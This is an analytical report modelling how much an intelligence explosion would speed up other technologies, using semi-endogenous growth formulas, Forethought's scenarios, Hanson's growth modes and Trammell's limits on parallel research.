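# How fast other technologies would follow an intelligence explosion

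## The question and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of AI systems that begins once those systems do the research that improves AI. Most people who write about it ask whether it will happen, how soon, and whether humans would stay in control. This report asks how much sooner other technologies would arrive. AI systems that can do AI research can presumably also do chemistry, medicine and engineering, which would speed up technologies that now look distant. If a technology is forty years away at today's pace, when would it arrive once AI does the research?

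The simplest answer is a division. Call the number of years of ordinary progress made in one calendar year the *speed-up*. With a speed-up of ten, forty years of progress take four. But some of those forty years may be *waiting time*, meaning physical or biological steps that more thinking cannot shorten with the tools at hand, such as following patients through a drug trial or letting an animal grow old. Write T for the distance at today's pace, W for the waiting time inside it and S for the speed-up. The technology then arrives after

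(T − W) / S + W years.

With T = 40, W = 10 and S = 10, the delay is 13 years, whereas dividing all of T by S would give four. Raising the speed-up to 100 only reduces the delay to 10.3 years, because nearly all of what remains is waiting. A new tool that replaces the slow step would then help more than a further speed-up, which is why waiting time is defined in terms of the tools at hand.

A forecaster who puts a technology forty years away, in the 2060s, may already have counted on help from AI. Dividing the forty years by the speed-up would then count that help twice.

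Two technologies come up often in this debate. *Whole-brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Molecular nanotechnology*, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the use of machines that build products by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. Nobody has built either in the form that enthusiasts describe. Much of the case for nanotechnology rests on *exploratory engineering*, which uses known physics to work out what a machine could do before anyone can build it. This method can show that a machine is possible and roughly how well it would perform, but very little about how long it would take to develop.

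### Three explosions

The research group Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other programs, and the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design work of semiconductor companies, which then need many months to refit factories and print new chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and a new factory takes years. A loop speeds up over time only if each doubling of its inputs more than doubles its output. Forethought puts the chance of this at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

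How fast other technologies follow depends a good deal on which feedback loop drives the explosion. An explosion in software alone could produce extremely capable AI while laboratories, factories and power stations remain the same as they were a year earlier. The AI could then contribute a huge amount of new thinking, but would have to use the old equipment. An explosion that runs through chip production starts more slowly, but it also produces robots and factories.

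A *technology explosion* is a large, sustained rise in the general rate of technological progress, driven by AI research labour. The term comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They reason that the supply of skilled researchers has historically limited how fast technology advances, and that AI would add to that supply. They measure *research effort*, the total research thinking done by people and AI, counted in equivalent human researchers.

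An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Today a company that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If robots can also do that work, the stock of machines can keep expanding without that limit. The natural measure of this growth is the *doubling time*, which is how long a stock of robots or power stations takes to double.

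MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the three as a feedback loop. Better AI supplies research labour, which speeds up technological progress, including in robotics, where one of the main obstacles is control, an AI problem. Capable robots then start the industrial explosion, and a larger industry makes more chips and electricity to run more AI. Industry also contributes to research directly, because robots can run experiments.

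Technology could also speed up without an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up. His example is economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Hanson found that such an economy could double within months, even if nobody in it was smarter than an existing human. In that model, whole-brain emulation causes the speed-up, while most other accounts treat it as one of the results.

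Yudkowsky also sketches a path that doesn't need robots. An AI that has improved itself works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the custom proteins to make molecular factories, and shortly afterwards it has nanotechnology and starts on faster processors. This puts nanotechnology near the start, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it late in the technology explosion. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, has already achieved one step of Yudkowsky's sketch by predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but no molecular factories followed. That doesn't refute the sketch, since its AI is far more capable than AlphaFold, but it is a small reason not to assume that the milestones will arrive together.

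### What starts the clock

A forecast of the form "so many years after AI does X" depends heavily on X. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost. Other definitions differ in the details. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and sets no condition on cost.

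The definition should still include cost. One case Yudkowsky considers is an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and very little happens. The easy discoveries have already been made, millions of von Neumanns achieve only slightly more than one, and hiring people is cheaper. Such an AI would pass many tests of ability without speeding anything up.

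*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, is slightly looser: great superiority in virtually all domains of interest. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better mind. He thought the difference profound, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

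If Vinge is right about that, forecasts conditional on AGI and forecasts conditional on superintelligence are not interchangeable. A superintelligence forecast may rest on a design that no number of human-level researchers would find, while an AGI forecast may depend mainly on how many copies are running. The two kinds of forecast also count years from different events. Suppose one person expects nanotechnology five years after superintelligence and another expects it fifteen years after AGI. Their predictions match if superintelligence comes ten years after AGI, but are nine years apart if it comes one year after.

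MacAskill and Moorhouse count from the point when AI research effort roughly matches that of all human researchers, rather than from either event. To show how that point might be reached, they imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, in a world with about ten million human researchers. Those AIs would already be AGI by most definitions, but they would add only about 1% to the world's research effort. AI research effort would have to double almost seven times to match human effort. How long AGI could exist without greatly changing the pace of science depends on how quickly those doublings happen.

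### From the last invention to the completion conjecture

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

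That date has passed, but Good's argument does not depend on it. The argument is narrower than the famous phrase suggests, because it concerns only who does the inventing. Good declined to speculate about what the later machines would come up with: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The engineer K. Eric Drexler was more willing to guess. His *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced molecular nanotechnology to a general readership, also forecast automated engineering, in which AI systems take over technical design. Drexler expected the two developments to reinforce each other. Molecular machines would build computers that run perhaps a million times faster than a brain, and AI on those computers would design further machines. Vinge later praised Drexler for showing how far technical improvement may go. Drexler's firmest arguments concern what physics permits rather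 than how quickly anyone would achieve it.

Vinge wrote that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he compared the change to the human advantage over evolution. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. Machines that run those experiments faster still would open a similar gap. Vinge thought that developments once expected to take "a million years" would likely happen in the next century. Taken literally, that is an average speed-up of ten thousand times, though he surely did not intend it that way. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

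Even if no one can predict how superintelligent machines will think, some facts limit how soon they could produce a new technology. A superintelligence would still face the same laws of physics, and on the first day it would have only the laboratories that people had already built. Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought existing models of the future would have to be thrown away once it arrived. These limits suggest that his claim is too strong and that we can still say something useful about which technologies would follow and when.

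The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes Bostrom's conjecture of that name as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. This is a reason to take whole-brain emulation seriously, since the conjecture implies that people will develop it if physics allows it and work continues. But the conjecture gives no dates or order of arrival, so "eventually" could mean next year or the year 50,000. Its condition can also fail, since a society could collapse or decide to stop development.

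People who write about superintelligence sometimes separate what a technology can do from how long it would take to develop. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the living cell as a guide to what nano-scale machines can do and treats the time needed to invent and mature them as a separate question. For that question, it cites the book's estimate that machine superintelligences running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans, but acknowledges that they would also have to spend time on physical tests. Faster thinking contributes to the speed-up in development, but the two are equal only when the work consists entirely of thinking.

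### A compressed century

People tend to use "how fast things would go" for three different quantities: the average pace of progress, the date when a given technology arrives, and the time between one arrival and the next.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as technological progress, along with new devices. The overall rate of progress is an average across fields, so it can be high while a particular field stands still. They point out that a century's worth of progress could take place in a decade with none at all in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. There is also no agreed unit for measuring advances as different as a theorem and a vaccine, so two people who weigh the fields differently could report different speed-ups for the same decade.

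A speed-up can also change the gap between two technologies' arrivals and the order in which they arrive. Suppose two technologies are twenty and forty years away at today's pace, and neither involves any waiting time. With a constant speed-up of ten, they arrive after two and four years. If the speed-up instead starts at one and doubles smoothly every year, t years yield (2^t − 1)/ln 2 years of ordinary progress, so the technologies arrive after 3.9 and 4.8 years, about eleven months apart. If the speed-up is a constant ten but eight of the nearer technology's twenty years are waiting time, which does not speed up, that technology arrives after 9.2 years, more than five years after the other.

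MacAskill and Moorhouse introduce their subject with a thought experiment that leaves out these complications. They compress the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the Moon landing in mid-1929. They put about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb, though counting from December 1938 to July 1945 gives nearer 240. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They then ask the reader to imagine the progress otherwise due by 2125 arriving in ten years. They add that a century of progress in a decade may be an understatement, and suggest that the better comparison would then be with the last millennium,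 which included the printing press, calculus and the steam engine.

Compression of this kind is uniform. It shortens every interval by the same factor, so events keep their order and one number is enough to redate the whole century. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if everything sped up together, history would take the same course, only faster. But they expect some things to speed up more than others. People would not think or learn any quicker, so in a second version of the thought experiment, technology changes at its historical rate while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

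The interval between the discovery of fission and the atomic bomb shows that a single gap can include very different kinds of work. Within about fifteen months of the discovery, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out on paper that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry was feasible. Much of the next five years went into deciding to build one and then building the enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Ten times as many physicists might have cut the fifteen months to a few weeks, but they would have done much less to speed up the construction.

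## A model of a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula that economists use to explain long-run growth to estimate how much faster science and engineering would go with ten times as many researchers, or ten million times as many. They conclude that once AI matches the human research effort, the following decade will more likely than not bring at least a century of technological progress. Several of their numbers are guesses, but the formula is short enough for anyone to try others.

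### The idea production function

The formula comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which technology improves because people do research, and growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps rising. Ideas have a special place in the theory because they are nonrival, a property that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, takes as the starting point: one factory's use of a design takes nothing away from the next factory. The *idea production function* gives the yearly growth rate of technology, g:

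g = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and A is the level of technology. Economists measure A as total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The constant α only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work more often when more of them work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at ¾, so a hundredfold rise in research effort makes progress about 32 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. They set β at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces growth about a fifth as fast.

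If research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β, where the growth in effort just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that human research effort grows at 4% a year, close to the historical average. Technology then grows at 0.75 × 0.04 / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which multiplies its level by about 3.5 over a century. They define "a century of progress" as this 3.5-fold increase.

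### Why progress needs ever more researchers

The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes about an eighteenth as much growth as before, a fall of about 7% a year over four decades.

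Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports that the research needed for a further improvement keeps rising in varied fields, not just in chips. Across the whole economy, research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, according to figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and colleagues. Those figures give a β of 3.1 with no allowance for duplication. Setting λ to ¾ attributes part of the decline in research productivity to duplication and lowers β to 2.4.

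How steep the decline looks depends on how progress is measured. Chips went through about twenty doublings in those four decades, so each doubling of density raised the number of researchers needed by only about 15%. A β of 3.1 means that each doubling of the whole economy's productivity raises the number needed more than eightfold. Doubling what an economy can produce from the same inputs is a far bigger achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and it takes more than half a century at the usual rate.

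### Six hundred times the research

Suppose technology is to grow ten times as fast as usual for a decade. R^¾ then has to rise tenfold at once, so R has to rise by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 21.5. Ideas will also get harder to find ten times as fast. To maintain the pace, research effort must keep growing at 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The product of 21.5 and 29 is about 620, which is how MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise 600-fold or more.

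Human research effort would grow more than fiftyfold over an ordinary century. After the allowance for duplication, the century would contain about 640 years of research at today's level. A decade containing the same total would produce the same progress, however the research was spread over the ten years. With the same allowance for duplication, a research force 250 times today's size throughout the decade would be enough.

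The 620-fold figure applies only if research effort jumps instantly at the start of the decade. If effort instead rises smoothly from today's level, most of the work falls in the last few years and the final level has to be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse's numerical check gives growth of around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation for continuous growth gives 2.2-fold a year, or about 2,700-fold. The required rise is therefore between a few hundred and a few thousand times, depending on how the growth is spread over the decade. The difference matters little if, as they expect, AI research effort grows far more than a thousandfold in that time.

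### How fast AI research effort might grow

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year after matching human effort. The computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. Meanwhile, the amount of hardware available to run models grows 2.5-fold each year. If developers used all of this to run more copies of the same AI researcher, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year.

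MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate, since developers could also run smarter models, and a few smarter researchers may achieve more than many average ones. Better methods for improving models after their main training might add another factor of three. However, one argument for the tenfold figure is weaker than the main text suggests. They argue that doubling *effective training compute*, which combines hardware and efficiency gains in training, roughly halves the cost of running a model. But one of the results they cite in a note, on how to divide a training budget between a language model's size and its data, implies that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. If so, a tenfold yearly gain in effective training compute would make models only about three times cheaper to run, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year.

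Their conservative scenario is lower still. They suppose that power shortages have stopped training runs from getting any bigger by the time AI reaches parity, and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining rise in software efficiency. Efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and hardware for running models doubles each year. Research effort grows about fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper puts the conservative figure at ten billion-fold, but both the scenario's table and the result below use ten million.)

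In the model's idea production function, fivefold growth raises technology to about 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, which is equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. This calculation treats growth as a series of yearly steps. If growth is continuous, the figure is about 280 years for fivefold growth and about 660 years for 25-fold growth.

Most of this progress comes late in the decade. In the fivefold case, the speed-up is close to one at parity, reaches ten after about two years and thirty after about four, and then levels off near forty. The first century of progress takes five and a half years, and the next 180 years of progress take the remaining four and a half. Two technologies that involve no waiting time and are twenty and forty years away at today's pace would arrive 2.9 and 3.8 years after parity, about ten months apart.

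The conservative scenario assumes that a lack of power prevents larger training runs, but that the hardware for running models still grows a thousandfold. These assumptions are in some tension, because better chips could provide part of that growth without more electricity, but probably not all of it. If the hardware did not grow at all and only efficiency improved, at 2.5-fold a year, the decade would bring about 125 years of progress, still slightly more than the target of a century.

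### The inputs in 2026

Most of the trends behind these estimates have held up or accelerated. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly above the paper's 4.5-fold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly gain in training efficiency at about sixfold, compared with the paper's threefold. At that rate, developers need about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability.

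MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how much less computing later models need to match an earlier model's ability. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing. It is easy to match an inefficient model with less computing, so sixfold seems the safer estimate for progress at the frontier.

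Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The paper's tenfold figure is near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's hardware capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a faster rise, 4.6-fold in a year, for the long tasks that AI agents carry out.

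Combining the tenfold fall in cost with 3.4-fold growth in hardware gives 34-fold growth a year instead of 25-fold. This partly double-counts cheaper chips, which both lower the cost of running a model and increase the number of chips that can be bought. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, so the overlap could be as much as a factor of 1.5. Research would also have to compete with paying customers for hardware. Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity, but the 25-fold estimate is based on research keeping a constant share of computing.

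None of these corrections changes the result much. Going from 25-fold to 34-fold raises the decade's total from about 660 years to about 730.

Some direct evidence on speed also exists, but only for AI development itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. The company's spending on computing was also growing fourfold a year, which would have sped up its work even without AI's help. A doubling in the speed of software research is weak evidence about chemistry or medicine, where researchers depend on different equipment.

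### Changing the parameters

The table gives the years of ordinary progress made in ten calendar years, for different growth rates of research effort and values of λ. It uses continuous growth and keeps the 4% growth of human research as the baseline.

| Yearly growth of research effort | λ = ¼ | λ = ½ | λ = ¾ | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 24 | 51 | 81 | 102 |
| 5-fold | 86 | 218 | 279 | 310 |
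| 25-fold | 368 | 585 | 658 | 695 |

Raising λ from ¾ to 1, which removes duplication altogether, adds only about thirty years in the fivefold case. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that λ might be higher for AI, because some apparent duplication may come from research taking in less able people as it expands, which wouldn't apply to copies of an AI. Judging by the table, this seems to hardly matter. A lower value matters much more. At λ = ¼ the conservative scenario falls short of a century, although a century in a decade is still possible if research effort grows 25-fold a year.

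The table also shows why large disagreements about the growth of AI tend to produce smaller disagreements about years of progress. At λ = ¾, a tenfold increase in research effort at the end of the decade adds a little over fifty years of progress, whether the total rises from a million to ten million or from a billion to ten billion. If the conservative scenario's figure for research effort is a thousand times too high, the estimate falls by about 155 years, to about 125.

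β has no effect on these figures, which is surprising for a parameter that stands for ideas getting harder to find. The reason is that the path with AI and the path without it run through the same ideas in order of difficulty. They reach a given level of technology after the same total amount of research, with duplication allowed for. β determines how much richer a century of progress makes people. It has no bearing on how many ordinary years match a decade of AI research, once the growth of human research is fixed.

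The result depends heavily on that growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that population growth, now about 1% a year and falling, ultimately limits the number of researchers. If human research effort also grew by only 1% a year from now on, ordinary progress would slow, and the conservative scenario would amount to about 930 years of it. In a field such as chip design, where the number of researchers has been growing at about 7% a year, the same scenario would amount to 170 years. The AI does the same amount of research in each case, but the ordinary year used for comparison is different.

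A more serious doubt is whether λ stays constant over such a range. The economists estimated the model's parameters from a period in which research effort rose about twentyfold, and the conservative scenario applies them to a ten-million-fold rise. There are no historical data on duplication at that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note that their result is much less clear under a variant from the economist Phil Trammell, which has steeper diminishing returns to parallel work.

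### Experiments and equipment

So far R has included only thinking. Research also needs laboratories, people to handle samples and pilot plants to test designs. If thinking becomes a million times more plentiful while the number of laboratories stays the same, the extra thinking will contribute less and less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and make an allowance for it. In the main text they raise the required growth of AI research effort tenfold, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. A note gives the model behind it, which splits research effort into thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

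R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, an immediate tenfold speed-up requires about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times, and thinking must then grow at 57% a year instead of 40%. Over the decade, thinking must increase about 7,400-fold in total, twelve times the original 620, so the tenfold allowance is roughly right for this schedule. It is too small for a smooth rise, because the requirement goes up thirtyfold, from 2,700 to about 80,000, though that is still far less than ten million. In the conservative scenario, freezing all physical labour and equipment for ten years reduces the decade's progress from 280 years to about 170. Freezing the hardware for running AI as well reduces it to about 72 years, which would miss the target.

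Whether this allowance is enough depends more on the shape of the formula than on the number 0.7. In the formula, more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. A hundred times the thinking in the same laboratories yields 25 times the research, and every further hundredfold increase multiplies research by 25 again, without limit. That is reasonable for modest changes, since a clever experimenter can get more out of a microscope than a careless one, but it is hard to believe for a ten million-fold change. If each discovery needs at least a few experiments, however well chosen, then the number of experiments a laboratory can run limits how many discoveries it can make, and more thinking can't raise that limit without new equipment. The 70% share comes from a world in which researchers and laboratories grew together, so we can't use it to work out where the limit is.

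The formula also has no term for waiting time. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that fixed lags of a few years would delay the start of a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. This is right for a lag that comes once, before the acceleration begins. But a technology that needs several slow experiments in a row, each designed using the results of the last, would face a new lag at every step.

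They have several replies to the worry about experiments. AI researchers could reanalyze existing data and develop theory. In fields such as biochemistry and materials science, they could often replace experiments with simulations. If equipment were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and designing the best experiments. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and move people into them, perhaps directed by AI scientists, and robots could take over later.

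MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example of thinking in place of experiment is AlphaFold. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce the protein structures that it predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that experiments still give finer detail that matters for drugs. Existing data can replace many new experiments only in fields that have already made many of the crucial measurements.

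### What the century consists of

Their main reply is that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science can make up for slow progress in fields such as medicine.

This is true on their broad definition of progress, which counts every intellectual advance. But A in the formula is total factor productivity, and the values of λ and β come from data on the productivity of the whole economy. A century of progress on that measure means that the economy produces about 3.5 times as much from the same labour and equipment. It would be very hard to achieve that through mathematics and software alone. If the fast-moving fields stayed at a tenth of the economy and productivity elsewhere did not change, their productivity would have to rise about 270,000-fold to raise the average 3.5-fold.

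In practice the share would probably shrink. When a product becomes very cheap and people don't want much more of it, they spend less on it, and further improvements add less to the total. American farming became much more productive during the twentieth century and now makes up less than 1% of the country's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this effect in their notes, and it works against the reply in their main text.

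"A century of progress in a decade" can mean two things, and the support for each is different. The first is that AI would produce as many new ideas in ten years as people would otherwise produce in a hundred. This is plausible even if most laboratories hardly change, because theorems and programs count as new ideas. The second is that the economy's technology would advance by a century in those ten years. The formula is designed to measure this second kind of progress, which requires the speed-up to reach construction, transport, health care and manufacturing, where the limits on equipment are tightest.

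Neither claim implies a date for a particular technology such as whole-brain emulation, since brain scanning could be one of the slow fields. The average is more useful for technologies that draw on many fields, because a delay in any one field affects them less, provided researchers can work around the slow parts.

### Extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth

An older method uses the history of economic growth instead of an idea production function. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson found that the human economy since the first hunters had grown steadily for long periods, with abrupt jumps between them. The approach goes back to his *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted a combination of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years.

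While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming began, the doubling time fell to about 900 years, some 250 times faster. After the Industrial Revolution, the economy doubled every 15 years, a further sixtyfold increase in speed. If a third jump were of similar size, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give a slower range of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

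He also used the earlier transitions to estimate how abrupt the next one might be. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from the trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. To estimate when the transition would come, he counted how many times the economy doubled in each era. The hunting economy doubled nine times before the next era began, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008. By that measure, a new transition was overdue. He got a date around 2075 when he compared our era with the growth of animal brains before humans, which went through 16 doublings.

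Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the figures for the first rest on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. Hanson said it would be foolish either to count on the pattern continuing or to ignore it. He also argued on economic grounds that machines that replace human labour could cause a third jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect nearly everything. He thought radical nanotechnology, by contrast, would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper, and that capital made up less than 10% of American output. On this argument, even a spectacular invention could barely change the growth rate.

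Hanson's forecast is much faster than the one from the idea production function. With that function, productivity ends up doubling about every 17 months in the fivefold scenario and about every eight months with 25-fold growth in research effort. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula counts only improvements in technology, while Hanson's doublings also include growth in the workforce and its equipment. Machine workers that can make more machine workers could expand an economy quickly even with little new technology.

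An expansion that fast could not last long on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If energy use grew in step with an economy that doubled every month, it would match that sunlight in just over thirteen months.

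## Limits on adding more researchers

In the idea production function with λ at ¾, a ten-thousandfold rise in research effort immediately makes progress a thousand times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that this can't hold for arbitrarily large efforts. Even with an unlimited number of today's engineers, using today's tools, a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. More engineers could try more improvements in each round, but they would still need the results of one round before starting the next.

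A second research team identical to the first may write the same paper, which adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of robots. Extra researchers help only if someone can split a problem into different tasks and combine the results. The exponent λ allows for some duplication, but with any positive λ a large enough team can still make progress arbitrarily fast. This assumption is widespread, and Trammell's *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists several forecasts built on the same growth theory, including two 2025 models of the feedback loops behind an intelligence explosion.

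### A ceiling on parallel work

Trammell adds a quantity called *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, carrying out, coordinating and recombining research. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw research effort R or the amount of effort P that this technology can put to use:

effective research = min(R, P)

The usual model applies as long as R is below P. Trammell thinks R has typically been below P, because tools improved fast enough that the number of researchers was the tighter limit. Once R passes P, more researchers add nothing until someone raises P. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are one technology that raises P.

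Even with many more chips, AI developers could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Experiments also include computations that can't start until others finish. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

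Nobody knows how high P is, but it is possible to calculate how high it would have to be for a decade to bring a century of progress. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year and the decade brings about 280 years of ordinary progress. If P stayed at 100 times the research effort at the start of the decade, the decade would bring only about 72 years of progress. If P stayed at about 400 times, it would still bring a century. If P began at 100 times and doubled every year, it would bring about 190 years.

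A century of progress in a decade could therefore still happen under a fairly low ceiling. But under a fixed ceiling of 400, a ten-million-fold rise in research effort would achieve no more than a 400-fold rise would. The calculation also uses one ceiling for all of science, although each field would have its own. Thousands of mathematicians can work on separate problems today, whereas the engineers in the factory have to share one production line.

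### Three outcomes for automated AI research

The ceiling also affects the software feedback loop that might start an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the usual argument that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Trammell adds that the outcome also depends on how fast better technology raises the ceiling.

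If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual model. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

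A small extension of the idea production function gives a simple version of these conditions. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips rises in proportion to A. Suppose also that the ceiling starts level with research effort and rises as A^φ. If φ is below 1, the ceiling binds, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λφ − β)

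Progress accelerates if λφ is greater than β, holds steady if the two are equal, and slows if λφ is smaller. If φ is 1 or more, the ceiling never takes effect and the exponent is λ − β, as in the usual model.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values and no ceiling, software progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. This takes almost three years if φ is 0.85, and never happens if φ is about 0.72.

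These inputs are shaky. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for λ/β also extends well below 1, where there is no explosion even without a ceiling. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's work as a reason such models may fail for very large amounts of research.

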